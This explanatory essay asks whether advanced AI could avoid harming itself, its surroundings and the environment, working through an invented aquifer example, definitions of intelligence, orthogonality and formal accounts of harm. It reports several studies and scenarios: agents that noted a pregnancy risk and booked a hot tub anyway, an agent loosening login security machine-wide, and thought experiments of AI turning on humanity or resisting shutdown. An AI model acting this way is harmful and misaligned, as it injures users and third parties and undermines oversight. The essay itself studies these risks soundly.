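# Whether advanced AI systems could be harmless to themselves, their surroundings and the wider environment

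## What the question asks

An AI system is harmless, in the broad sense used here, if it can work for years or decades without damaging itself, the people and things around it, or the wider environment. Whether advanced AI could meet that standard depends partly on engineering and partly on what intelligence is. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) links the two by proposing that a system that erodes its own internal structure loses intelligence over long horizons, whatever it achieves in the meantime. If theories like this are right, and if they also apply to damage to the system's surroundings and the wider environment, a sufficiently intelligent machine would be harmless almost by definition. If they are wrong, people will have to secure harmlessness separately, through how they build the system and what work they let it do.

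Chatbot users have probably seen a narrower kind of harmlessness, such as a chatbot declining to explain how to build a bomb. Refusing such requests matters, but it does not settle the broader question, because a machine can wear out its own parts or drain a shared resource while carrying out a request that nobody would think of refusing.

### Harmlessness in conversation

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI system aligned with human values if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They had in mind a text-only assistant, so their notes on "harmless" concern what it writes. It should not be offensive or discriminatory, should refuse to help with dangerous acts, and should take care with advice that could have serious consequences. An appendix gives a more general definition, in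 which the assistant always tries to avoid doing anything that harms the humans it serves. That definition covers damage to animals, rivers or the assistant's own hardware only if the damage also harms those people.

A few months later Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model to be harmless and deliberately left the word undefined. They asked crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to provoke a language model into helping with something like a bank robbery or into using toxic language. At each turn the model produced two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies, then used its scores to train the assistant. By this measure the method worked. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up by the same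 group, reports that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness data alone. But the measure is one person's judgement of one reply, made on the spot, so it includes harm that happens elsewhere or decades later only if the worker thinks of it.

This gap mattered less while assistants only wrote text. Developers now also build agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, and a harmless request to such an agent can lead to harm. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, describe an agent asked to set up one restricted account on a computer. It changed the login settings for the whole machine, which allowed a weaker form of sign-in on every account. They call this an unintended behaviour, meaning an unsafe action that departs from what the user meant, even though the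 instruction was harmless and no adversary interfered. Their definition excludes simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because they expect more capable agents to make fewer of them. Harmlessness in the broad sense rules out such slips too, because the user still loses the file.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave, distinguishes three kinds of risk. With "misaligned goals", the assistant pursues the wrong objective, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. With "execution errors", it understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. With "harmful instructions", the danger lies in doing what the user asked, and refusal mainly addresses this third kind.

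The two companies have also widened what they mean by harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its models. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harms to third parties, non-human beings, society and the world, and to give more weight to harms that are widespread or hard to reverse. It adds that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice. OpenAI asks its models to keep side effects small and, where possible, reversible, for users and non-users alike. Both companies admit that their models do not always meet these aims. Still, widening harm from rude or dangerous replies to harms "to the world" goes most of the way from the older sense of the word to the broad one.

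### Where the damage can fall

Suppose that an AI irrigates a farm from an aquifer, a layer of rock and sediment that stores water. The aquifer holds 1,000 units and refills by 20 units a year. The crops do best on 40 units a year, so the AI pumps 40. The aquifer then loses 20 units a year and runs dry after 50 years, when the rock compacts and yields no more water, however much rain falls. If the AI pumped only 20 units a year, the water level would hold indefinitely. The AI can also do damage by running its pumps so hard that they burn out, or by lowering the water around the farm until a neighbour's well goes dry.

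The compaction has a real counterpart. Heavy pumping can close the pore spaces that used to hold water, which can permanently reduce how much an aquifer system can store, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *Land Subsidence*. Compacted sediments stay as they are even if the water level rises again, and most of the compaction caused by historically low levels is irreversible, according to USGS's *Aquifer Compaction due to Groundwater Pumping*. Some compaction does reverse as an aquifer refills, but researchers think the permanent kind now dominates in California's Sacramento Valley, according to ScienceAlert's *California's Drought Has Now Caused Irreversible Damage to a Crucial Aquifer*. The invented aquifer is simpler than these because it keeps its full capacity until the last unit is gone.

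The farm illustrates the three kinds of things an AI system can damage. The system itself includes the pumps, the controller, its software and its stored data. The surroundings are the people, objects, files and accounts within direct reach of the system's actions, such as the neighbour's well. The wider environment consists of shared and living systems, including climates and economies, that the system's actions affect only indirectly or after a delay. The aquifer is one of these.

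The surroundings and the wider environment overlap, since the same pumping lowers both the well and the aquifer. They differ in how soon the damage shows and how easily anyone can trace it. A neighbour whose well fails in August knows where to complain, but the aquifer's loss of 2% of its water in the first year is easy to miss when the harvest is excellent. A system that is careful at one of these levels may also not be careful at the others. A controller that protects its pumps by running them gently around the clock may take just as much water out of the ground. OpenAI's examples of side effects, such as sending emails, deleting files, spending money and expanding permissions, nearly all concern the surroundings, so a model could handle every one of them well without showing how it would treat an aquifer.

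A system is harmless to itself, on any sensible reading, if it avoids needless wear and breakage, and this gives it no claim to keep running. Nobody need object when a controller protects its own parts by stopping a pump before it overheats. But if the controller kept the farmer from switching it off, it would be protecting itself at the farmer's expense. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as ends in themselves, and allows such considerations only where they strictly serve the instructions a model is following. Being harmless to itself in this sense does not conflict with that rule.

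### Agents, rewards and horizons

Much of the research on these kinds of damage borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard textbook account. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the irrigation controller. A state is the situation at a given moment, so far as it bears on what happens next: how much water the aquifer holds, how wet the soil is, how hot the pumps are. An action is one of the options open to the agent, such as pumping 40 units this year. While the aquifer still holds water, the state of the store changes by a simple rule, in which W is the water at the start of a year and a is the amount pumped:

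W(next year) = W(this year) + 20 − a

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, such as "pump 40 units whenever the soil is dry". The agent may have learned it, or a programmer may have written it. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, such as one point for every unit of water that reaches the crops. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

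The textbooks call everything outside the agent its "environment", which is easily confused with the natural environment. "Task setting" is a safer name for the states, actions and rules that an agent works in. Sutton and Barto count whatever the agent cannot fully control as outside it, so the agent is not the same as a whole animal or robot. This holds even for things the agent understands, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and still fail to solve it. By this definition the farm's pumps lie outside the agent, although anyone who asks whether the system damages itself will count them as part of the system. The task setting may leave out the aquifer altogether. Engineers who train the controller in a simulated farm might model soil and pipe pressure but not groundwater. The resulting policy could not respond to a falling aquifer, because two situations that differed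 only in the groundwater would look the same to the agent.

Time enters through the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that researchers write as γ. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for each step that the reward lies in the future, so that it works to increase the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Even a γ slightly below 1 can leave the fiftieth year with very little weight. The horizon is how far ahead the consequences that influence the agent's choice extend. With a horizon of ten years and no discounting at all, pumping 40 delivers 400 units of water and pumping 20 delivers 200, and the empty aquifer never enters the comparison. The two policies draw level only in year 100, when each has delivered 2,000 units, and from then on the gentler one stays ahead. A controller with a ten-year horizon that drains the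 aquifer has therefore made no error. It has found the right answer to the problem that its designers set.

The system also bears no one ill will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses far larger dangers than a dry farm, argues that a decision criterion, a policy, a set of available actions and an environment can together produce harmful behaviour without anger or ambition. It also cautions that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a real, trained system will act on it. The same applies here, so a claim about how a particular system will behave needs evidence about that system.

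### Predicting the damage, caring about it, being able to avoid it

The controller can spare the aquifer by its own choice only if it predicts the damage, the prediction counts against the action, and it is able to take a better action. "Caring" is a convenient word for the second condition. The word means only that the agent is less likely to take an action that it expects to cause a loss, and doesn't imply feelings.

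Each requirement can fail while the others hold. Prediction fails if the controller has no gauge in the aquifer, or if it wrongly estimates the yearly refill at 40 units; it will then drain the store however much weight it gives to the future. Caring fails if the controller forecasts the dry year correctly but doesn't act on the forecast, because its reward counts only the water that reaches the crops. Ability fails if the pumps have a single speed, or if the farmer has ordered 40 units a year and the controller has no authority to deliver less. People may impose this last limit on purpose. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the scope the user has agreed, even when a step outside it seems to be in the user's best interest; the model may only point out the problem and ask. Under such a rule, the controller could warn the farmer about the aquifer every spring for fifty years and still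 empty it.

Others have made similar distinctions. Askell and colleagues observed that an agent that wanted only to satisfy someone else's desires could still act against them, because it was mistaken about the world or unable to carry out what it intended. Anthropic traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The two texts are not fully independent, since Amanda Askell is the lead author of both. Anthropic's "wisdom" is also narrower than the ability required on the farm, because even a wise controller cannot slow a pump that has only one speed.

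The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A groundwater gauge fixes a failure of prediction but does nothing for a controller whose reward ignores groundwater. From outside, the failures look alike, because in each case the pump runs and the water level falls. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built tests that partly distinguish them. In one, a colleague asks a computer-using agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, another shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and no page mentions the conflict. Several widely used models took harmful actions of this sort in most runs. The booking site always offered a safe alternative, so lack of a better option was not the cause. Models that reasoned in writing before they acted often noted the conflict and confirmed the booking anyway, so in many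 cases ignorance was not the cause either.

Indifference to harm probably does not fully explain these models' behavior, because most of them stopped when the user stated the same danger in a single sentence. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version with spending limits in place of safety limits. In both versions, facts on a screen tended not to affect the agent's decision, although safety facts did somewhat more often. An agent can correctly predict a harm, and give weight to the same harm in other circumstances, without the prediction affecting what it chooses.

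## Whether being intelligent implies being harmless

The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested often noticed a danger, wrote it down and went ahead anyway. Whether a more intelligent agent would have stopped depends on what "intelligent" means, and researchers have never settled on one meaning. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists seventy-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Most concern learning, reasoning or reaching goals, but a few mention survival. K. Warwick, for instance, defined intelligence as "the mental ability to sustain successful life". The psychologist C. L. Burt, by contrast, called it "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Legg and Hutter found it difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one.

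The main difference that matters for harmlessness is between definitions of intelligence that measure only how well a system reaches its goals, whatever those are, and definitions that also require it to look ahead or to last.

### Success at goals

Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They use "environment" to mean a task setting, and they leave the goal open because different individuals want different things. They also point out a problem with comparing animals' intelligence by survival or number of offspring, since bacteria might then count as the most intelligent life on Earth.

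They then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is one task setting, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that setting. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that reproduces the setting. Each extra digit halves the setting's weight, so simple settings count most. The sum runs over every task setting a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate K in general, so Υ is a definition but not yet a usable test.

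The formula for Υ has no term for damage. Suppose one setting rewards an irrigation controller only for water delivered over ten years, so that heavy pumping earns the most, and another penalizes it heavily whenever the water level falls, so that sparing the aquifer earns more. An agent with a very high Υ would do well in both settings. It would be able to protect an aquifer, but would do so only where that earned more reward.

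Damage lowers the score when it reduces the agent's reward, as when a controller burns out its pumps in the first month and delivers nothing afterwards. The definition therefore penalises some self-damage, although it doesn't mention damage. Damage to others, or damage that occurs after the rewards stop, doesn't affect the score.

### Foresight and survival

The computer scientist Nilsson (2009), in the *Preface* to his history of AI, calls intelligence the quality that lets an entity function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". This definition doesn't guarantee harmlessness, though it sounds closer to it, since a system that drains its own water supply shows little foresight. Nilsson treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and thinks "smart cameras" have a little and people have a great deal. An irrigation controller that looks ten years ahead has more foresight than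 a camera but can still empty the aquifer. The word "appropriately" doesn't rule out harm either, because pumping that suits the farmer's harvest may deplete the neighbour's well.

A much more demanding definition comes from astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, ask whether a whole planet could be intelligent. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and forms part of how its air, water and living things work together. They propose five properties that such a planet should have:

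- emergence, meaning behaviour that belongs to the whole and that nobody could predict from the parts;
- information flowing through planet-wide networks;
- information that has meaning for the system, as a change in oxygen does for living things that respond to it;
- the organisation of a complex adaptive system, in which many semi-independent parts produce a pattern that then influences the parts;
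- autopoiesis, or self-maintenance, meaning that the system keeps producing the conditions it needs to continue.

Frank and colleagues call people and their technology today an "immature technosphere". It has most of these but lacks self-maintenance, so they rank the present Earth below an Earth with a mature biosphere and no technology. In a simple model they describe, a civilisation heats its planet faster than natural processes such as rock weathering can respond, and in one run the population falls by half within three centuries. A mature technosphere would monitor its effects on the planet and deliberately adjust. They see an early sign of this in the worldwide effort to protect the ozone layer.

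On this view, being intelligent is incompatible with wrecking the habitat, but the intelligence belongs to the planet. Frank and colleagues doubt that a benevolent dictator who managed the whole Earth well would count as planetary intelligence, because the control would be local. One machine could therefore be very capable, or very careful, without making its planet intelligent. The proposal is speculative, and according to the University of Rochester, where Frank works, he and his colleagues call it a "thought experiment".

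### Sternberg's paradox

The psychologist Robert Sternberg makes a fuller case for including survival in the definition of intelligence, and he applies it to individuals as well as groups. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, Sternberg (2019) argues that almost every definition of intelligence mentions adaptation to the environment, but intelligence tests measure a group of related skills, such as vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning. Psychologists refer to these skills collectively as "general intelligence". Sternberg contrasts this with "adaptive intelligence", the kind that helps a species or its genes to survive.

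Sternberg's opening example is Krypton, the home planet of Superman. A distinguished scientist, Jor-el, warns that the planet is about to explode. The people ignore him, and in the original story everyone dies except his son. Sternberg argues that letting themselves all die contradicts any definition of intelligence as adaptation, whatever they might have scored on a Kryptonian intelligence test.

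Sternberg thinks people on Earth behave in much the same way. They keep changing the climate, although scientists overwhelmingly agree that they are doing it. Neither general intelligence nor scientific literacy predicts people's views on climate change well. People also pollute the air, and researchers have linked this pollution to about 4.2 million deaths a year. They were clever enough to create antibiotics but now overuse them until bacteria become resistant. Meanwhile, average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century. It seems paradoxical that a species could become more intelligent and more dangerous to itself at the same time, so he considers several ways to resolve this.

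One view is that general intelligence has nothing to do with biological adaptation. Sternberg replies that a species could then be so intelligent that it wiped itself out, leaving nobody to decide whether the argument was valid. He also asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. Neither reply is very strong, because a claim can be true with nobody left to check it, and an ability that evolved because it aided survival can still be used in ways that threaten it.

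Sternberg raises two objections to the idea that intelligence may help individuals but not species. The first is that researchers have no clear idea of what individual adaptation is. They check intelligence tests against school grades, income and job ratings, which reflect what one culture values. In Alaska, he and his colleagues found that Yup'ik children could take a dog sled across scores of miles of frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks. Most of their teachers would die if they tried. The second objection is that dirty air and resistant bacteria also harm individuals, including those who profit from them. This objection is better, though it doesn't cover people who profit and die before the harm arrives.

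Some writers on extraterrestrial life have proposed that intelligent species always destroy themselves, which would explain why none has visited Earth. Sternberg rejects this on the grounds that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so skills that destroy a species must be called something else. But if technological species did tend to destroy themselves, the next one would be in just as much danger whatever its skills were called.

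The most natural explanation may be something other than intelligence, such as greed, narcissism or a lack of wisdom. Sternberg once added wisdom to his theory of "successful intelligence", alongside creative, analytical and practical skill, but he now considers that only a partial solution. Someone who invents a weapon that could end civilisation, makes sure that it works and plans its delivery flawlessly lacks wisdom but excels at the other three skills, and so still counts as highly intelligent unless wisdom is a requirement. Adaptive intelligence avoids this problem because it treats behaviour that undermines survival as unintelligent, however skilful it is.

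In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), an article about education, Sternberg widened the idea of adaptive intelligence to include helping other people and future generations to survive and thrive. An employee who devises a profitable industrial process may earn a promotion, but has not acted in an adaptively intelligent way if the process pollutes. Sternberg also made wisdom a component of adaptive intelligence, describing it as balancing one's own interests with those of others, over the long and short term, guided by "positive ethical values".

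### Wisdom under another name

An obvious objection is that Sternberg has relabelled wisdom, or good values, as intelligence. He anticipates a form of this objection, that a scientific concept of intelligence should be free of values, and answers that the usual concept contains values too. Somebody decided that continuing a number series shows intelligence and that finding ways to prevent a disaster does not, and that decision reflects what a particular culture values.

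This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence tests are neutral, but it doesn't answer the worry that one word now covers both skill and aims, which makes it harder to tell which is missing. Sternberg concedes part of this point when he writes that if intelligence means general intelligence, then the view that greed and short-term thinking cause the damage "might indeed be largely correct".

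Suppose two irrigation controllers forecast and plan equally well, but one spares the aquifer because its designers gave weight to groundwater, while the other drains it because its designers did not. Sternberg would call the first more intelligent, while Legg and Hutter could rate them equal. This disagreement is about the meaning of "intelligent", and no measurement of the controllers could settle it, because both sides already agree on what each machine can and will do.

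The choice of definition still has practical consequences. AI companies often report how well their models do at mathematics, programming and science, using problems that resemble those in intelligence tests. A reader with Sternberg's meaning in mind could mistake a high score for proof that a model is safe for the planet, but his own examples all involve people with plenty of test-taking ability doing great damage. Anyone who adopts his definition has to find out whether a machine is harmless before calling it intelligent.

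It is also unclear what adaptation would mean for a machine. Sternberg's 2019 standard is the survival of a species or a gene pool, and a computer program has neither. The nearest equivalent might be the survival of the program and its copies. On that reading, a system that secured its own copies while harming everyone else would meet the standard, so adaptation alone would not imply harmlessness. The system would fail the 2021 version only because that version adds an ethical requirement to show concern for other people and for members of other species.

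### A prediction about machines

There is a version of the idea that does not rely on a special definition:

1. An intelligent system foresees the consequences of its actions.
2. It avoids foreseen damage to whatever it depends on.
3. It depends on itself, its surroundings and the wider environment.

If all three are true, an intelligent system will avoid any damage it foresees to itself, its surroundings and the wider environment. "Intelligent" can have Legg and Hutter's meaning here, so the conclusion is a prediction about how capable machines will behave, and it could turn out to be wrong.

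There is good reason to expect capable machines to foresee many consequences of their actions. An agent that does well at many tasks must handle some in which early actions have late consequences, and it can hardly do so if it ignores them. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it implausible that a machine could be brilliant enough to overpower humanity yet ruin the world by crudely misunderstanding its instructions, because he considers weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. Jones and colleagues similarly expect simple mistakes to become rarer as agents improve.

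Pinker's argument works well against disasters that start with a blunder, but less well where there is no blunder, as with the controller whose ten-year horizon makes draining the aquifer the right answer. Even a skilled agent also cannot foresee everything. Legg and Hutter stress that an intelligent agent has to deal with situations nobody could wholly anticipate, and a controller with no gauge in the aquifer may have nothing to base a forecast on.

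*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), an analysis of how intelligence and motivation are related, describes a less obvious limit. In standard models of decision-making, information has no value to an agent if it will never change what the agent does. If acquiring such information takes time or computing power, the agent may rationally prefer to do without it. A controller whose reward ignores groundwater therefore has no reason to install a gauge or study how aquifers compact, so it may fail to foresee the damage. In that case, more intelligence would improve its forecasts of the harvest but not its understanding of the aquifer.

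### Protecting what one needs

Almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep itself and its resources in working order, even if it cares about no one else. Bostrom develops this point at length. But that reason covers only what the system needs, and the farm example shows how little this may protect.

Suppose the controller has perfect foresight, a very long horizon and no discounting, and its only goal is to deliver water. It can do better than either draining the aquifer or pumping gently from the start by pumping 40 units a year for 49 years, until 20 units remain, and 20 a year from then on. In the long run this delivers more water than emptying the aquifer, and it remains permanently 980 units ahead of the gentle policy. The supply never fails, but the aquifer stays at 2% of its original level, and the neighbour's well went dry long ago. The controller has protected its own supply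 while badly damaging the aquifer for the other people who use it.

A real aquifer would probably compact well before that point, and a controller that predicted this would stop earlier, but still at the level that suited its own pumping. It would spare the neighbour only if it gave the neighbour's well some weight or somebody limited how much it could pump.

How much a machine depends on the rest of the world is a separate question from how intelligent it is. James Lovelock, who developed the idea that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, imagined in *Novacene* (2019) machines that think far faster than people. He argued that they would need a cool planet, as people do, and would therefore want to keep the living things that help to regulate its temperature. Present-day AI systems depend on people and on a tolerable climate, because they run on hardware that people manufacture,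 power, cool and repair.

However, Lovelock's argument applies only to the parts of the environment that keep machines cool. A planet could stay cool enough for computers after losing most of its wetlands and many of its species. The machines might also find another way to cool themselves, and then they would have no practical reason to keep the forests.

Dependence can end in other ways. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to calculate more digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as that gets it the most digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour changes immediately. Its aim was the same throughout, so years of good conduct would have been poor evidence of what it would do later.

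Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more forceful version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a machine far more capable than humans to kill people as a by-product of its own projects, without hating them. For example, a machine that kept building factories and power plants could make the Earth too hot for people to live on. Lovelock predicts nearly the reverse, mainly because he expects the machines to go on needing an Earth that suits living things, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to outgrow that need. No machine of the kind either book describes exists, so both predictions rest on reasoning about what such machines would want and be able to do.

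Human behavior is a partial test of the argument, and Sternberg's examples count against it. People can foresee climate change and depend completely on the climate, yet their carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2018. A defender could answer that humanity is not a single agent. Each person gets the full benefit of burning fuel but shares the harm with billions of others, whereas a single long-lived machine in charge of an aquifer would bear more of the harm it caused. That answer has some force, but it applies only to resources that one system controls and expects to keep needing, which excludes most of the wider environment.

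### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

A more general question behind these disputes is whether a machine could understand perfectly well that it was doing harm and not mind. Bostrom thinks it could. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that, in principle and with few exceptions, an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal, meaning something that it wants for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's meaning. Despite his optimism, Pinker makes a similar distinction in *Enlightenment Now* between being smart and wanting something.

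Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act well. One possible answer is David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume being right, because even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might also be very good at planning but lack a faculty needed to fully understand morality.

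Bostrom borrows an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still plan with great skill, whether or not he is rational. A controller with a ten-year horizon is similarly indifferent to everything after its tenth year. It could forecast the dry year perfectly and still not change its plan.

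The agents that noted the danger of the hot tub and booked it anyway are a small practical example of the thesis. They do not prove it, because it concerns all possible minds, but they show that present-day systems can recognise a harm without changing what they do.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenge how people use the orthogonality thesis. They say the standard argument that AI threatens human survival combines this thesis with the claim that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control. They think the claim about superintelligence needs a broad notion of general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for narrow skill at choosing means to given ends. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses and doesn't work. An agent that is intelligent in the broad sense could presumably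 also reflect on its goals, and might come to see counting sand forever as pointless.

That is a serious criticism of the argument about human extinction, but it gives less support to the hope that intelligence brings harmlessness. The ability to question a goal does not determine what an agent will conclude, and a machine that gave up counting sand might take up something worse. A controller with only the narrower kind of intelligence could still empty an aquifer, and Müller and Cannon themselves accept that such AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

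Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible. It leaves open which ones developers will build, so it does not predict that intelligent machines will be harmful. To predict what goals a particular machine will have, he suggests looking at which goal its designers meant to give it, whether they had the skill to do so, and what it inherits if it is made by copying a human brain. Today's language models have a much looser kind of inheritance because they learn from human writing, and they may pick up some concern for people and the environment from it. That concern would depend on what people wrote and how developers trained the model, and a model trained differently could be just as intelligent without it.

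## What counts as harm, and whether all of it could be avoided

Nobody can say whether a machine could avoid all harm for fifty years without first deciding what counts as harm. A model that picked up some concern for others from human writing would have learned it from people who disagree about this, and philosophers disagree too. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent ones. Replacing it would be awkward for people who regulate machines, since the proposal for the European Union's AI Act refers to harm more than 25 times.

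### Worse off than otherwise

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from what it describes as the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Suppose the irrigation controller pumps 40 units a year and the neighbour's well goes dry. The controller has harmed her if the well would have held had it pumped 20, but not if a drought would have emptied the well whatever the controller did. A person can be harmed without ending up badly off. For example, a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize harms her, even though she still has a large sum left.

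The account has a problem with what philosophers call pre-emption, where something else would have done the same damage. Suppose a second farm would have pumped the same water if the controller had left it in the ground. The neighbour's well would have gone dry anyway, so by the definition the controller did not harm her. The second farm did not harm her either, because it pumped nothing. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

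Both groups of researchers repair the definition with a causal model, a set of equations showing which events depend on which. Beckers and colleagues change the action while holding some other facts at their actual values. Here they hold fixed the fact that the second farm did not pump. If the controller had pumped 20 units instead, the well would have had water, so the controller's pumping caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by leaving out any effect the controller's restraint would have had on the other farm. This matters a great deal for pollution and overuse, where people often excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have done it.

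A causal model does not settle every case. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob and thereby stops a more skilled thief from stealing two, and a bystander who shoots Bob dead because she cannot otherwise save him from being tortured to death. The same equations describe both cases, yet the thief seems to have harmed Bob and the bystander does not. They conclude that people are considering the direct effect of the thief's act but the total effect of the bystander's, and that anyone asking whether an act was harmful has to specify which effect they mean.

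Failing to help raises a different difficulty. Suppose the controller could send spare water to a farm across the valley, where the crops are dying, and doesn't. The farmer is worse off than if it had, so on the simplest reading the controller has harmed him, along with everyone else it could have helped. Both groups avoid this result by adding a default, which somebody has to choose. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as sending no water, and measure harm against what would have followed from it. Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being, and find harm only if the person ends up below it. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. If the controller's owner had signed a contract to supply the farm,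 the default would be to send water, and failing to send it would count as harm.

Over long periods, a policy also affects who is born. Decades of good harvests affect who moves to the district, who marries and when they have children. Many of the people living there when the aquifer runs dry would never have been born if the controller had pumped less, so they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Because of this, which Derek Parfit called the "non-identity problem", the counterfactual comparative account misses much of the slowest damage. One remedy is to compare places instead of people. Whoever lives in the valley in year 50 will have a full aquifer under one policy and an empty one under the other.

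Comparing places also helps with rivers, which on the usual view have no interests of their own. "Harm to the river" might be shorthand for harm to the people and animals that use it, which covers most cases but leaves out any value the river has apart from its users. Both formal definitions of harm need a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and Beckers and colleagues note that this need not be the harmed party's own. For instance, one may use a parent's view of what is good for a child to judge whether the parent harms the child by refusing ice cream. Somebody could likewise write a utility function for a river, based on its summer flow, temperature or number of species. Anyone can check the measurements, but people still have to decide which changes make a river worse, and anglers may decide differently from the owners of a hydroelectric dam.

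### Two treatments that save the same number of patients

Two policies can do equal good on average and still differ in how much harm they do. Richens and colleagues show this with an invented disease that kills half of the patients whom nobody treats. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. The allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered unaided, so half of those it kills would have lived. For 100 patients the expected results are:

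| | Recover | Die, and would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

If the default action is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under treatment but would have lived without it. That is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Treatment 2. The expected benefit is the probability that a patient recovers under treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for Treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either treatment, whereas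 they say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1.

An agent will share the doctors' preference if its designers subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility:

V = U − λh

Here U is the utility, h is the harm and λ is the agent's "harm aversion". Treatment 1 has an expected score of 0.8 whatever λ is, and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above zero favours Treatment 1. If Treatment 1 is out of stock, the agent will use Treatment 2 only if λ is below 3, because giving no treatment scores 0.5. An agent with a higher λ, or one that refuses to cause any harm, will leave everyone untreated, and 50 patients in every hundred will die instead of 20.

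Avoiding most of the harm can mean giving up much less benefit than avoiding all of it. Richens and colleagues used a published model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, to compare each dose with no dose. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared on a different dose, which no trial can observe directly.

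The whole approach has the same limitation, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, or the same valley both with and without pumping. Records of outcomes alone are therefore not enough to tell who would have been all right anyway. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on the harm. For a live-or-die outcome, this limit is the smaller of the probability of surviving untreated and the probability of dying under treatment. It is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent that relied on it would be cautious enough but could no longer tell the harmless treatment from the harmful one.

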